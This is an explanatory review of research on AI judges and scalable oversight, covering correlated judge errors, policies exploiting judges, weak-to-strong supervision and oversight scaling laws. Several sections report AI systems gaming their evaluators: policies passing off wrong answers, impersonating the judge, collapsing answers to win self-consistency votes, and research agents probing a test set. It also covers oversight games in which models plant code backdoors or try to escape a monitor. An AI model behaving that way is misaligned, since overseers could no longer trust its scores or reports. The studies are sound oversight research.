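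*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same four-option questions. When both models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

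Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that each get 90 percent of four-option questions right, chance agreement is 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, their similarity is 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

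Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. Judges also gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. This pattern held for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that their results don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

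Kohli (2026) later measured judges directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and comparing their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap.

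The most useful test of the shared-signal assumption compares strong judges with weak ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each agreed with the reference labels 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Wrong reference labels may account for some of that correlation. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, two otherwise independent judges that each disagreed with 8 percent of the labels would show a correlation of about 0.36.

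The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07, which seems to contradict the idea that all judges share one signal. The low correlation suggests that weak judges could improve a strong panel, but the small judges were wrong on about a third of all pairs. Based on the average error rates, a small judge would have been wrong on roughly 43 percent of the pairs that a frontier judge got wrong, so it would correct a little over half of those mistakes, when a coin flip would correct half. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges scored 91.5 percent, below the 93.3 percent of the three frontier judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3 percent against 68.0.

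### What ensembles can and can't do

Researchers tried ensembles of reward models before they tried panels of AI judges, and early results were encouraging. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), used either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score with a penalty for disagreement. Both methods prevented overoptimization in best-of-n selection, but with PPO they also needed a small KL penalty.

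In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality. These results may differ from Coste and colleagues' because Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which may reflect habits that every reward model learns, while Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold reward model.

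The same limit appears with language-model judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models from different families. Accuracy on math problems rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. In Afrin and Shihab's test on math problems, a five-judge average picked a correct answer from 32 candidates on 10 percent of the prompts, although at least one candidate was correct on about 37 percent. Single judges scored about 3 points lower on average. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

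Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They set the judges to accept only about a third of the answers, so that the models would learn to abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On new questions, a Llama model trained with this judge refused to name 98 percent of the former capitals it had known. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the two models trained with that vote refused 85 and 95 percent. The models still knew the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama model got 94 percent of the refused capitals right.

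This experiment also narrows down what Zhou's policy could have learned. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, Yue and Vance's policies mostly memorized it for that one question. They applied only the form of an answer, such as its length, or a rule about a whole category to new questions. Zhou's wrong answers fooled judges on new questions, so the policy must have learned something reusable. Zhou found that the accepted wrong answers became shorter and stayed neatly structured, and concluded that the errors lay in the arithmetic and not in surface tricks. But the reusable habit could be brevity itself, since shorter working gives a judge fewer steps to fault, and neither paper tests this.

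### Making the judge answer first

Zhou instructed the 4-billion-parameter judge to solve each problem itself before scoring. This did not help much, as the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time.

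A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is therefore

f = (1 − s) × c,

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, and c is the chance that a wrong answer from the judge matches the policy's. Since c is at most 1, f can't exceed 1 − s. Zhou's judge solved 93 percent of the problems when it couldn't see the policy's answer, which caps f at 7 percent. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem exceeded this cap tenfold, so the policy's answer must have influenced its own.

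Correlated errors still matter because they raise c. Zhou's figures imply that c was about 0.17, while in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data it was about 0.6. With c at 0.6, a judge that solved 70 percent of the problems its policy failed would still accept 18 percent of the wrong answers.

A more capable judge clearly helps when it has to answer the problem itself before judging, because each additional problem it can solve lowers the cap on its false-positive rate. When judges only scored the answers they saw, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters lowered the false-positive rate after training from 91 to 77 percent. Having the judge answer first can make results worse if the judge is too weak. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared how often a judge approved its pick with how often the pick passed its tests. Answering first widened the gap between these rates from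 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, and narrowed it from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge.

The drawback is that the judge also rejects correct answers to problems it can't solve. Kim and colleagues found that when models were graded against another model's answers, those more accurate than the grader scored too low. A policy would therefore get no credit for becoming more accurate than its judge. This drawback is hidden in Zhou's setup because the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems and the handicapped policy only about 20 percent.

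Zhou trained a policy for two rounds using a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answers. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve. The comparison between solving and scoring judges may also exaggerate the benefit of answering independently. In the runs with a Gemma policy, the scoring judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the solving judge had 2,048 and could use its reasoning mode, which may explain some of the improvement.

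The policy also must not be able to change the judge's answer. Some methods take a vote among the policy's own answers and use the most common one in place of an answer key. In Shafayat and colleagues' *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a policy trained this way came to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which earned a high reward because its answers always agreed with each other. One model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) worked out the correct result to science problems and then gave 0 as its final answer. Yue and Vance avoided this by collecting the votes once, from the untrained model, so the policy couldn't change them. On average, their policy scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of a policy trained with the answer key.

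### Tasks with no single answer to match

The cap relies on an exact match, but most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. Two good programs can have almost no lines in common, and two good letters of advice can recommend different things. A judge that accepts only answers like its own will reject good ones, and letting it decide whether a different answer is just as good means it is again assessing how the answer looks. This probably explains part of the gap that remained on programming tasks, which was 0.23 even for a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered first.

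Zhou suggests that judges could commit to something other than an answer, such as a set of tests or a scoring guide. Tests suit programs well because their results don't depend on how convincing the code looks. A scoring guide is weaker, since a judge still has to decide whether the answer meets it. Liu and colleagues gave a judge the gold judge's guides, and policies still learned to exploit it. Debate, in which a second model argues against the answer, doesn't need an exact match, but the judge must still tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

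## Does the evaluator's own ability matter, or its lead over the policy?

Developers keep training more capable policies, so they need to know how long a given judge will stay good enough. One view, the *gap account*, is that oversight depends on the judge's lead over the policy. If so, a judge that works today will fail as policies improve, and developers must keep upgrading judges to maintain the quality of oversight. The alternative, the *judge account*, is that the judge's own error rate matters most. A judge that rarely accepts wrong answers would then remain useful for stronger policies, and one that often accepts them would be a poor choice even for a weak policy.

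### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the most detailed model of how oversight depends on both sides' capabilities. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get something past it. Each side has an Elo rating, as in chess, and only the difference between the ratings matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

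With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a 400-point lead it wins 91 percent of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so Engels and colleagues relate them to general capability, using each model's Chatbot Arena rating. They assume that skill at the game stays at a minimum while a model is too weak to play, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off when further capability can't improve the model's play.

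They checked this shape on a simple counting game. Players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. When language models wrote programs to play it, the weakest models scored at the minimum and the strongest had leveled off, since a model that has found the winning strategy can't improve any further.

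An overseer that has reached its plateau gains nothing from further capability. The adversary may not have reached its own plateau, so the overseer's lead can shrink even while both models become more capable. Returns also diminish before the plateau. Increasing the overseer's lead from zero to 400 rating points adds 41 percentage points to its chance of winning, but the next 400 points add only 8.

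Between the floor and the plateau, the overseer's lead at the game is

c + m₁ × (overseer's general rating) − m₂ × (adversary's general rating),

where c is a constant, and the slopes m₁ and m₂ measure how much each side's game rating rises per point of general capability. If the slopes are equal, only the gap in general capability matters. If m₂ is zero, a more capable adversary is no harder to oversee, and only the overseer's own ability matters. The two accounts are therefore special cases of one model, and which of them is closer to the truth can vary from task to task.

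### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues estimated these slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to identify a secret killer among the players, and the villagers are the overseers. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge picks the side it believes. In Backdoor Code, the adversary changes a program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one input the adversary chose, and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

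| Game | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Adversary's skill as capability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Nearly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance of successful oversight when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's. The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge that guessed would be right 50 percent of the time.

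In Debate and Wargames, the slopes support the judge account, because more capable adversaries were barely harder to oversee. Backdoor Code is closer to the opposite case, where the adversary's ability matters most. However, more capable models wrote working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding the ones that worked, so the steep slope reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

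The success rates are rough extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range narrower than 400 points, so to estimate success at a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side would plateau. The slopes can also change with the dataset. In debates about questions from BoolQ, more capability made little difference to either side.

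### Chains of overseers

If a weak model can't oversee a much stronger one directly, it might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, the total gap is G points, and an overseer has an advantage of a points over an equally capable adversary. A chain of n equal steps then succeeds with probability

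(1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))^(−n).

If G is 800 and a is 400, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps succeed 25 percent of the time and four steps 33 percent, the highest rate for any chain with these values. With a fifth step, the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If a is zero, each step succeeds less than half the time however small the gap, so adding steps can't help. A single step is then best, although it succeeds only 1 percent of the time. A chain is therefore useful only if the task already favors the overseer.

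In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middling range of gaps and one step was best for large ones. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps, so chaining is not an extra improvement on top of them. In a post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that the chance of success falls quickly to zero by a gap of about 1,000 points. (For Debate, it should level off near the 50 percent that guessing achieves.)

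If the first overseer in a chain has already reached the plateau, one step is best, because every later overseer is equally good at the task. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but in practice a flaw that the first overseer misses could make the next one less reliable. Engels and colleagues note that such dependencies could compound errors.

In these games, Engels and colleagues only prompted models to act as adversaries and did not train them against the overseer. The models therefore never had thousands of attempts in which to learn what a particular overseer lets through. The slopes could be quite different with such training.

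### Testing both accounts in a training loop

Wang designed the judge-hacking experiment to distinguish the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead over the policy during training. The two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, initially solved 33 and 61 percent of new math problems. They trained against eight frozen judges from several model families, in 12 pairings. Some pairings had different judges with similar leads over the policy, so their results should have been similar if the lead were what mattered.

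Wang measures a judge's discrimination by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's starting accuracy. To measure how deeply a policy exploited a judge, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80 percent of correct answers, and then tracked its false-positive rate f, starting from f₀:

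depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

A depth of 0 means the judge is no easier to fool than before training, and a depth of 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. The table averages depth over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Depth | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.8 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 61% |
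| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 44% |
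| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 43% |

Depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead over the policy. Only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The last column shows why depth matters, since the weakest judges ruined the policy's accuracy while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge left it unchanged. In these runs, a better judge helped mostly by doing less damage.

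Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge led the smaller policy by 2.4, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge led the larger policy by only 1.5. If the gap account were right, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as many steps to reach a depth of 0.5. It took about 26, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90. The result of the second comparison also went against the gap account.

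Switching policies under the same judge also made little difference. Four judges trained both policies, and each judge's lead was more than a point smaller over the larger policy. Yet the depth was nearly the same for three of them and lower for the fourth.

Even so, 12 pairings can't formally separate the two accounts. For any one policy, the lead is the judge's log-odds minus a constant, so AUC and lead rank the judges identically. Only comparisons between policies can separate the accounts, and Wang had only two policies. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

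Within each family, the policy exploited the larger judge less deeply, which agrees with most of the judge-size comparisons in writing tasks. But size is a poor way to compare judges from different families. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the final exploitation depth for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

AUC doesn't fully explain the differences either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost identical AUCs against the same policy but ended at 0.67 and 0.82. Wang searched for a better predictor and found one that correlated at 0.95 with depth in the first eight pairings, but it did no better than AUC on three new judges. AUC ranked those three correctly, but a random ordering would too one time in six. The judges were off-the-shelf models, and AUC may predict less well for fine-tuned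 ones like Huang and colleagues' verifier.

A judge weaker than its policy is the case that matters most for supervising future models, and Wang barely tested it. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3 0.6B, was only slightly weaker, solving 58.5 percent of the problems to the policy's 61 percent. The policy exploited it about as fast and as deeply as it exploited a judge of its own size. But both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so a larger effect could not have shown up. Kenton and colleagues did use a judge weaker than the policy, and found that weakening it further sped up reward hacking.

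All of Wang's runs used grade-school math, with two to four repeats per pairing and judges that answered without reasoning. The exploits were mostly ordinary wrong solutions written fluently, and the policies were probably too weak to find cleverer ones. If a more capable policy could discover what a particular judge overlooks, the policy's ability would matter more, as expected under the gap account. The evidence therefore favors the judge account for weak policies but provides little basis for a conclusion about strong ones.

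### When a weak supervisor is enough

One of Wang's side results suggests that a large lead may also be unnecessary because a judge doesn't need to be very capable to bring out an ability the policy already has. Fifty steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the accuracy of the larger policy's randomly sampled answers by 23 percentage points. But when the policy always chose its most likely next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The policy had mostly learned to give its best answer more consistently. Training against true correctness had a similar effect early on.

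Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this idea the basis of a research program at OpenAI. They argued that a strong pretrained model may already be able to tell, for instance, whether its code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do.

To test this, they trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained a copy of the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

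(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. An extra training term encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This helped most when the two models were far apart, and for the smallest supervisor and the largest student it raised the median recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40 percent when the models were close in size but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. With the same supervisor, a larger student recovered less of the gap, so the size of the gap clearly mattered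 in chess.

In a small test on chess, Burns and colleagues also passed the labels through a chain of two intermediate-size models, each trained by the one before. This improved recovery on chess, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all when the students were reward models. Weak supervision worked worst on reward modeling, which amounts to building an evaluator and is the task closest to alignment. Students there usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

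The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between them was large, a student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all of its training data once. This resembles overoptimization but has a different cause. The student was imitating fixed labels, so it had no reward to raise by finding answers that the supervisor overrated. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement-learning step, so their results don't show that a weak judge can safely score a model's answers during that kind of training.

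They also warn that their setup may be too easy. Their models had read a lot of human text about these tasks, and knowledge beyond human level might be harder to bring out. Future models may also imitate human supervisors, including their errors, much better than GPT-4 imitated a small model. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that later experiments still found a gap between students trained with weak supervision and students trained on true labels.

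*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* comes closer to the loop because it used reinforcement learning with scarce, noisy or self-generated rewards. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of math in pretraining, improved on math under all three conditions. With only eight training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in math gained 30 points on a standard test before its reward leveled off. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 11 points, and its reward leveled off much sooner. The researchers concluded that the Llama model was memorizing answers. Once half of the training problems had wrong answer labels, the Llama model's results on new problems got worse, even though its training reward rose about as fast as before.

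The researchers then changed the policy and kept the supervision the same. They gave a Llama base model more math pretraining and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model then improved under all three kinds of weak supervision, so whether a weak reward was good enough depended on what the policy already knew.

### Which errors the student inherits

A supervisor's accuracy and its distance from the student may both be the wrong things to measure. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that can represent some of a supervisor's errors but not others. In their simplest case, with squared error as the measure,

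supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A,

where A is the error the student would have with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor whenever the filtered part is larger than A. Suppose A is 1 and two supervisors each have an error of 5. If the student filters out 4 of the 5 points, its own error is 2, but if it filters out only 1, its error is 5. The supervisors are equally accurate, and one trains a much better student.

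Goel and colleagues studied real language models and likewise found that the benefit of weak supervision didn't depend on the supervisor's accuracy alone. It also depended on how much the supervisor's knowledge complemented the student's.

Li and Cai prove that a developer can't always tell from unlabeled data which supervisor is better. They construct two situations in which every supervisor and student behaves identically but the best supervisor differs, so the developer needs some trusted labels to choose. Their results cover a student that learns from fixed labels in a simple linear way, and may not carry over to a policy that earns reward by exploiting its evaluator's errors.

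### Automated researchers and the weak-to-strong gap

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train a stronger model with a weak supervisor (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, as a reward model does. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 percent in five more days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

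Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One, which recovered 78 percent of the gap, first prompted the untrained student in several ways to pick the better reply. It then estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on each kind of example and combined the supervisor's and student's answers using Bayes' rule. Where the supervisor seemed unreliable, the training label came mostly from the student's answers.

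The 97 percent figure probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were optimizing against the test set. Some ran many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, while others changed one uncertain prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. On coding problems, agents tested the programs by running them, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified hacks like these. But the agents were themselves being scored by an imperfect evaluator, and they exploited it in ways the researchers hadn't predicted.

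Results on other datasets are more informative. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to judging math and code, changing only the settings. The better one recovered 94 percent of the gap on math and 47 percent on code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved there. The other recovered 75 percent on math but made results worse on code. This second method relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

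The team also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the untrained model's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. They suspect that the model had more knowledge than their prompts drew out, since the prompts allowed only a one-token answer. Even if they are right, a developer who relies on this kind of method needs to know whether the model lacks an ability or just isn't showing it, and the weak supervisor can't tell.

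## What goes wrong even when the evaluator is perfect?

If a task has known answers, researchers can estimate how much a flawless judge of final answers would help by running a control that rewards the policy for correct answers. Any mistakes the policy still makes in that run can't be due to evaluator error.

### What true answers added

| Experiment | With the usual evaluator | With the true reward | Runs with the true reward |
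|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, hard math | Peak accuracy 72.6% | Peak accuracy 77.3% | 1 |
| Wang, 1.5B policy, grade-school math | No clear gain | +5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Wang, 0.5B policy, grade-school math | No clear gain | +2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9) | 2 |
| Zhou, grade-school math without reasoning | No gain | About +3 points | 3 |
| Razin and colleagues, general requests | Faster gains for the first couple of epochs, then an earlier plateau | Slower gains at first, but for longer | 3 |

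The rows use different measures, so comparing their numbers doesn't show which evaluator was worst. Kenton and colleagues report the best result during each run, Wang reports the accuracy after 150 steps, and Razin and colleagues report a reward on an arbitrary scale.

The first row is the most informative because the policy was capable and the problems were hard. The policy started slightly below 66.7 percent, so training with the judge added at least 6 points, and training with true answers added 4.7 more than that. At its peak, the judge-trained policy got 27.4 percent of new problems wrong, and a perfect evaluator would have removed about a sixth of those errors.

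Comparing peak accuracy makes the judge look better than it was. Accuracy later fell under the judge but leveled off with true answers, so the gap was larger by the end of the run. The figures are also less certain than they look, because Kenton and colleagues compared one run with three and, as they note, their statistics treat several answers to one question as independent.

Wang's results depend on how the policy picks its words. When the smaller policy sampled its answers at random, its accuracy on training problems rose from 23 percent to a peak of 47 percent, whether it was trained with true answers or with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The larger policy peaked at 75 percent with true answers and 72 percent with that judge. Most of the early rise was the gain in consistency described earlier, which training with a decent judge can produce almost as well as training with true answers.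 For the larger policy, training with true answers also improved its best answers.

Zhou concludes that the policy sets the ceiling on what any reward can teach. That goes further than the experiment does. Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by not letting it reason, and training was very brief. DPO learns only from questions where the policy gave both a right and a wrong answer. At 20 percent accuracy and four answers per question, that is at most

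1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59 percent

of the questions, or about 75 per round. The small gain may say more about this recipe than about rewards in general.

The last row shows that training on the ground-truth reward doesn't always produce the best result, because reward variance also affects how fast the model learns. The "true" reward in that experiment was itself a reward model, so it was perfect only by definition.

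Such controls are even harder to interpret with some Qwen models. Training with meaningless rewards improved their scores on a standard math test almost as much as training with true answers did, but it barely improved Llama and OLMo models. If a model improves with any reward at all, getting similar results from the judge's rewards and true answers is weak evidence that the judge is good.

### A policy can't learn from answers it never writes

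Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has only a 0.8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Wang's main runs used eight attempts per problem. A 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 3,000. Until an attempt succeeds, even a perfect evaluator scores every attempt zero, so the policy learns nothing.

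The odds get much worse when a solution needs several unlikely steps. If it needs five steps and the policy has a 1 in 20 chance of finding each, a complete solution appears on average once in 3.2 million attempts. It takes almost 10 million attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

If the evaluator instead rewarded each correct step, the policy would need about 60 attempts to find the first step and, after learning it, about 60 more for each later step, or roughly 300 in all. Such an evaluator is no more accurate about final answers than an answer key. It helps because it gives the policy something to learn from before the first full success. But Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can leave a policy stuck on mediocre answers.

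The same limit applies to bad behavior. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that if none of a policy's outputs display a trait, training can neither increase nor decrease it. If a policy would deceive its users only in some unusual situation, and that situation never comes up in training, then training doesn't penalize the deception.

Researchers disagree about how far exploration limits real training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that training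 had made the models more reliable at what they could already do, without giving them new ways to reason.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 30 percent of the time and the other half 2 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solves almost every problem at least once, while the trained model solves only half of them.

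One reply to this work is that giving a model many attempts rewards lucky guesses. A model can reach a short numerical answer through faulty reasoning, and training shows a larger benefit when researchers count only solutions whose reasoning is also sound. Another reply is that the training runs were too short. After much longer training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved some unfamiliar tasks on every attempt, even though the original model never solved them in repeated attempts.

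*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* partly explains the earlier results. During training, each pattern of reasoning kept a fairly stable success rate, and the policy improved mainly by using the more successful patterns more often. In that case the evaluator only has to favor one existing pattern over another, which is much easier than recognizing a new kind of solution.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Learning to solve easier problems can raise p, the chance of solving harder ones. Exploration limits what a model can learn in a particular run, and longer training on well-chosen problems can raise that limit, but a more accurate evaluator can't.

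### Learning the training problems

A policy can also earn a high score on its training problems without getting better at new ones. Kenton and colleagues trained on half their problems and kept the other half for validation. The gap between training and validation reward was much larger with true answers than with the judge.

Kenton and colleagues say they don't understand why, but a second experiment may help explain it. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy trained with true answers improved faster on those problems and ended up worse on new ones. With the judge, the gap between the training problems and new ones widened only a little. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular ones.

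The policy's behavior fits this explanation. When trained with the judge alone, it learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 percent through training it did so in about 90 percent of its solutions. This trick doesn't depend on the problem, so it works just as well on problems the policy has never seen.

The smaller gap is therefore no reason to prefer the judge. A developer who tracked only the judge's scores on new problems would see them rise and might correctly conclude that the policy was generalizing, but would not see that the exploit was part of what generalized.

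When the evaluator scores against true answers, validation on new problems reveals memorization, but the evaluator can't correct it because it gives full marks to a memorized answer. More training problems would help, but a more capable evaluator that scores the same final answers would not. Evidence for the size of this effect is limited because the main comparison had only one run with true answers.

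### Different aims can earn the same score

Even good results on new problems leave open why the policy behaves well. A policy's average score in training is

the sum, over all prompts and outputs, of P(prompt) × P(output given prompt) × score.

If two policies write the same outputs with the same probabilities on every training prompt, this sum is the same for both, whatever the scores are. One policy might be trying to help the user and the other trying to please the evaluator. More accurate scores can't separate them, because there is no difference in the outputs to score.

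This problem appeared in simple reinforcement learning games before it became a concern for language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had earned the same score as getting the coin.

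Shah and colleagues (2022) gave further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it kept losing reward.

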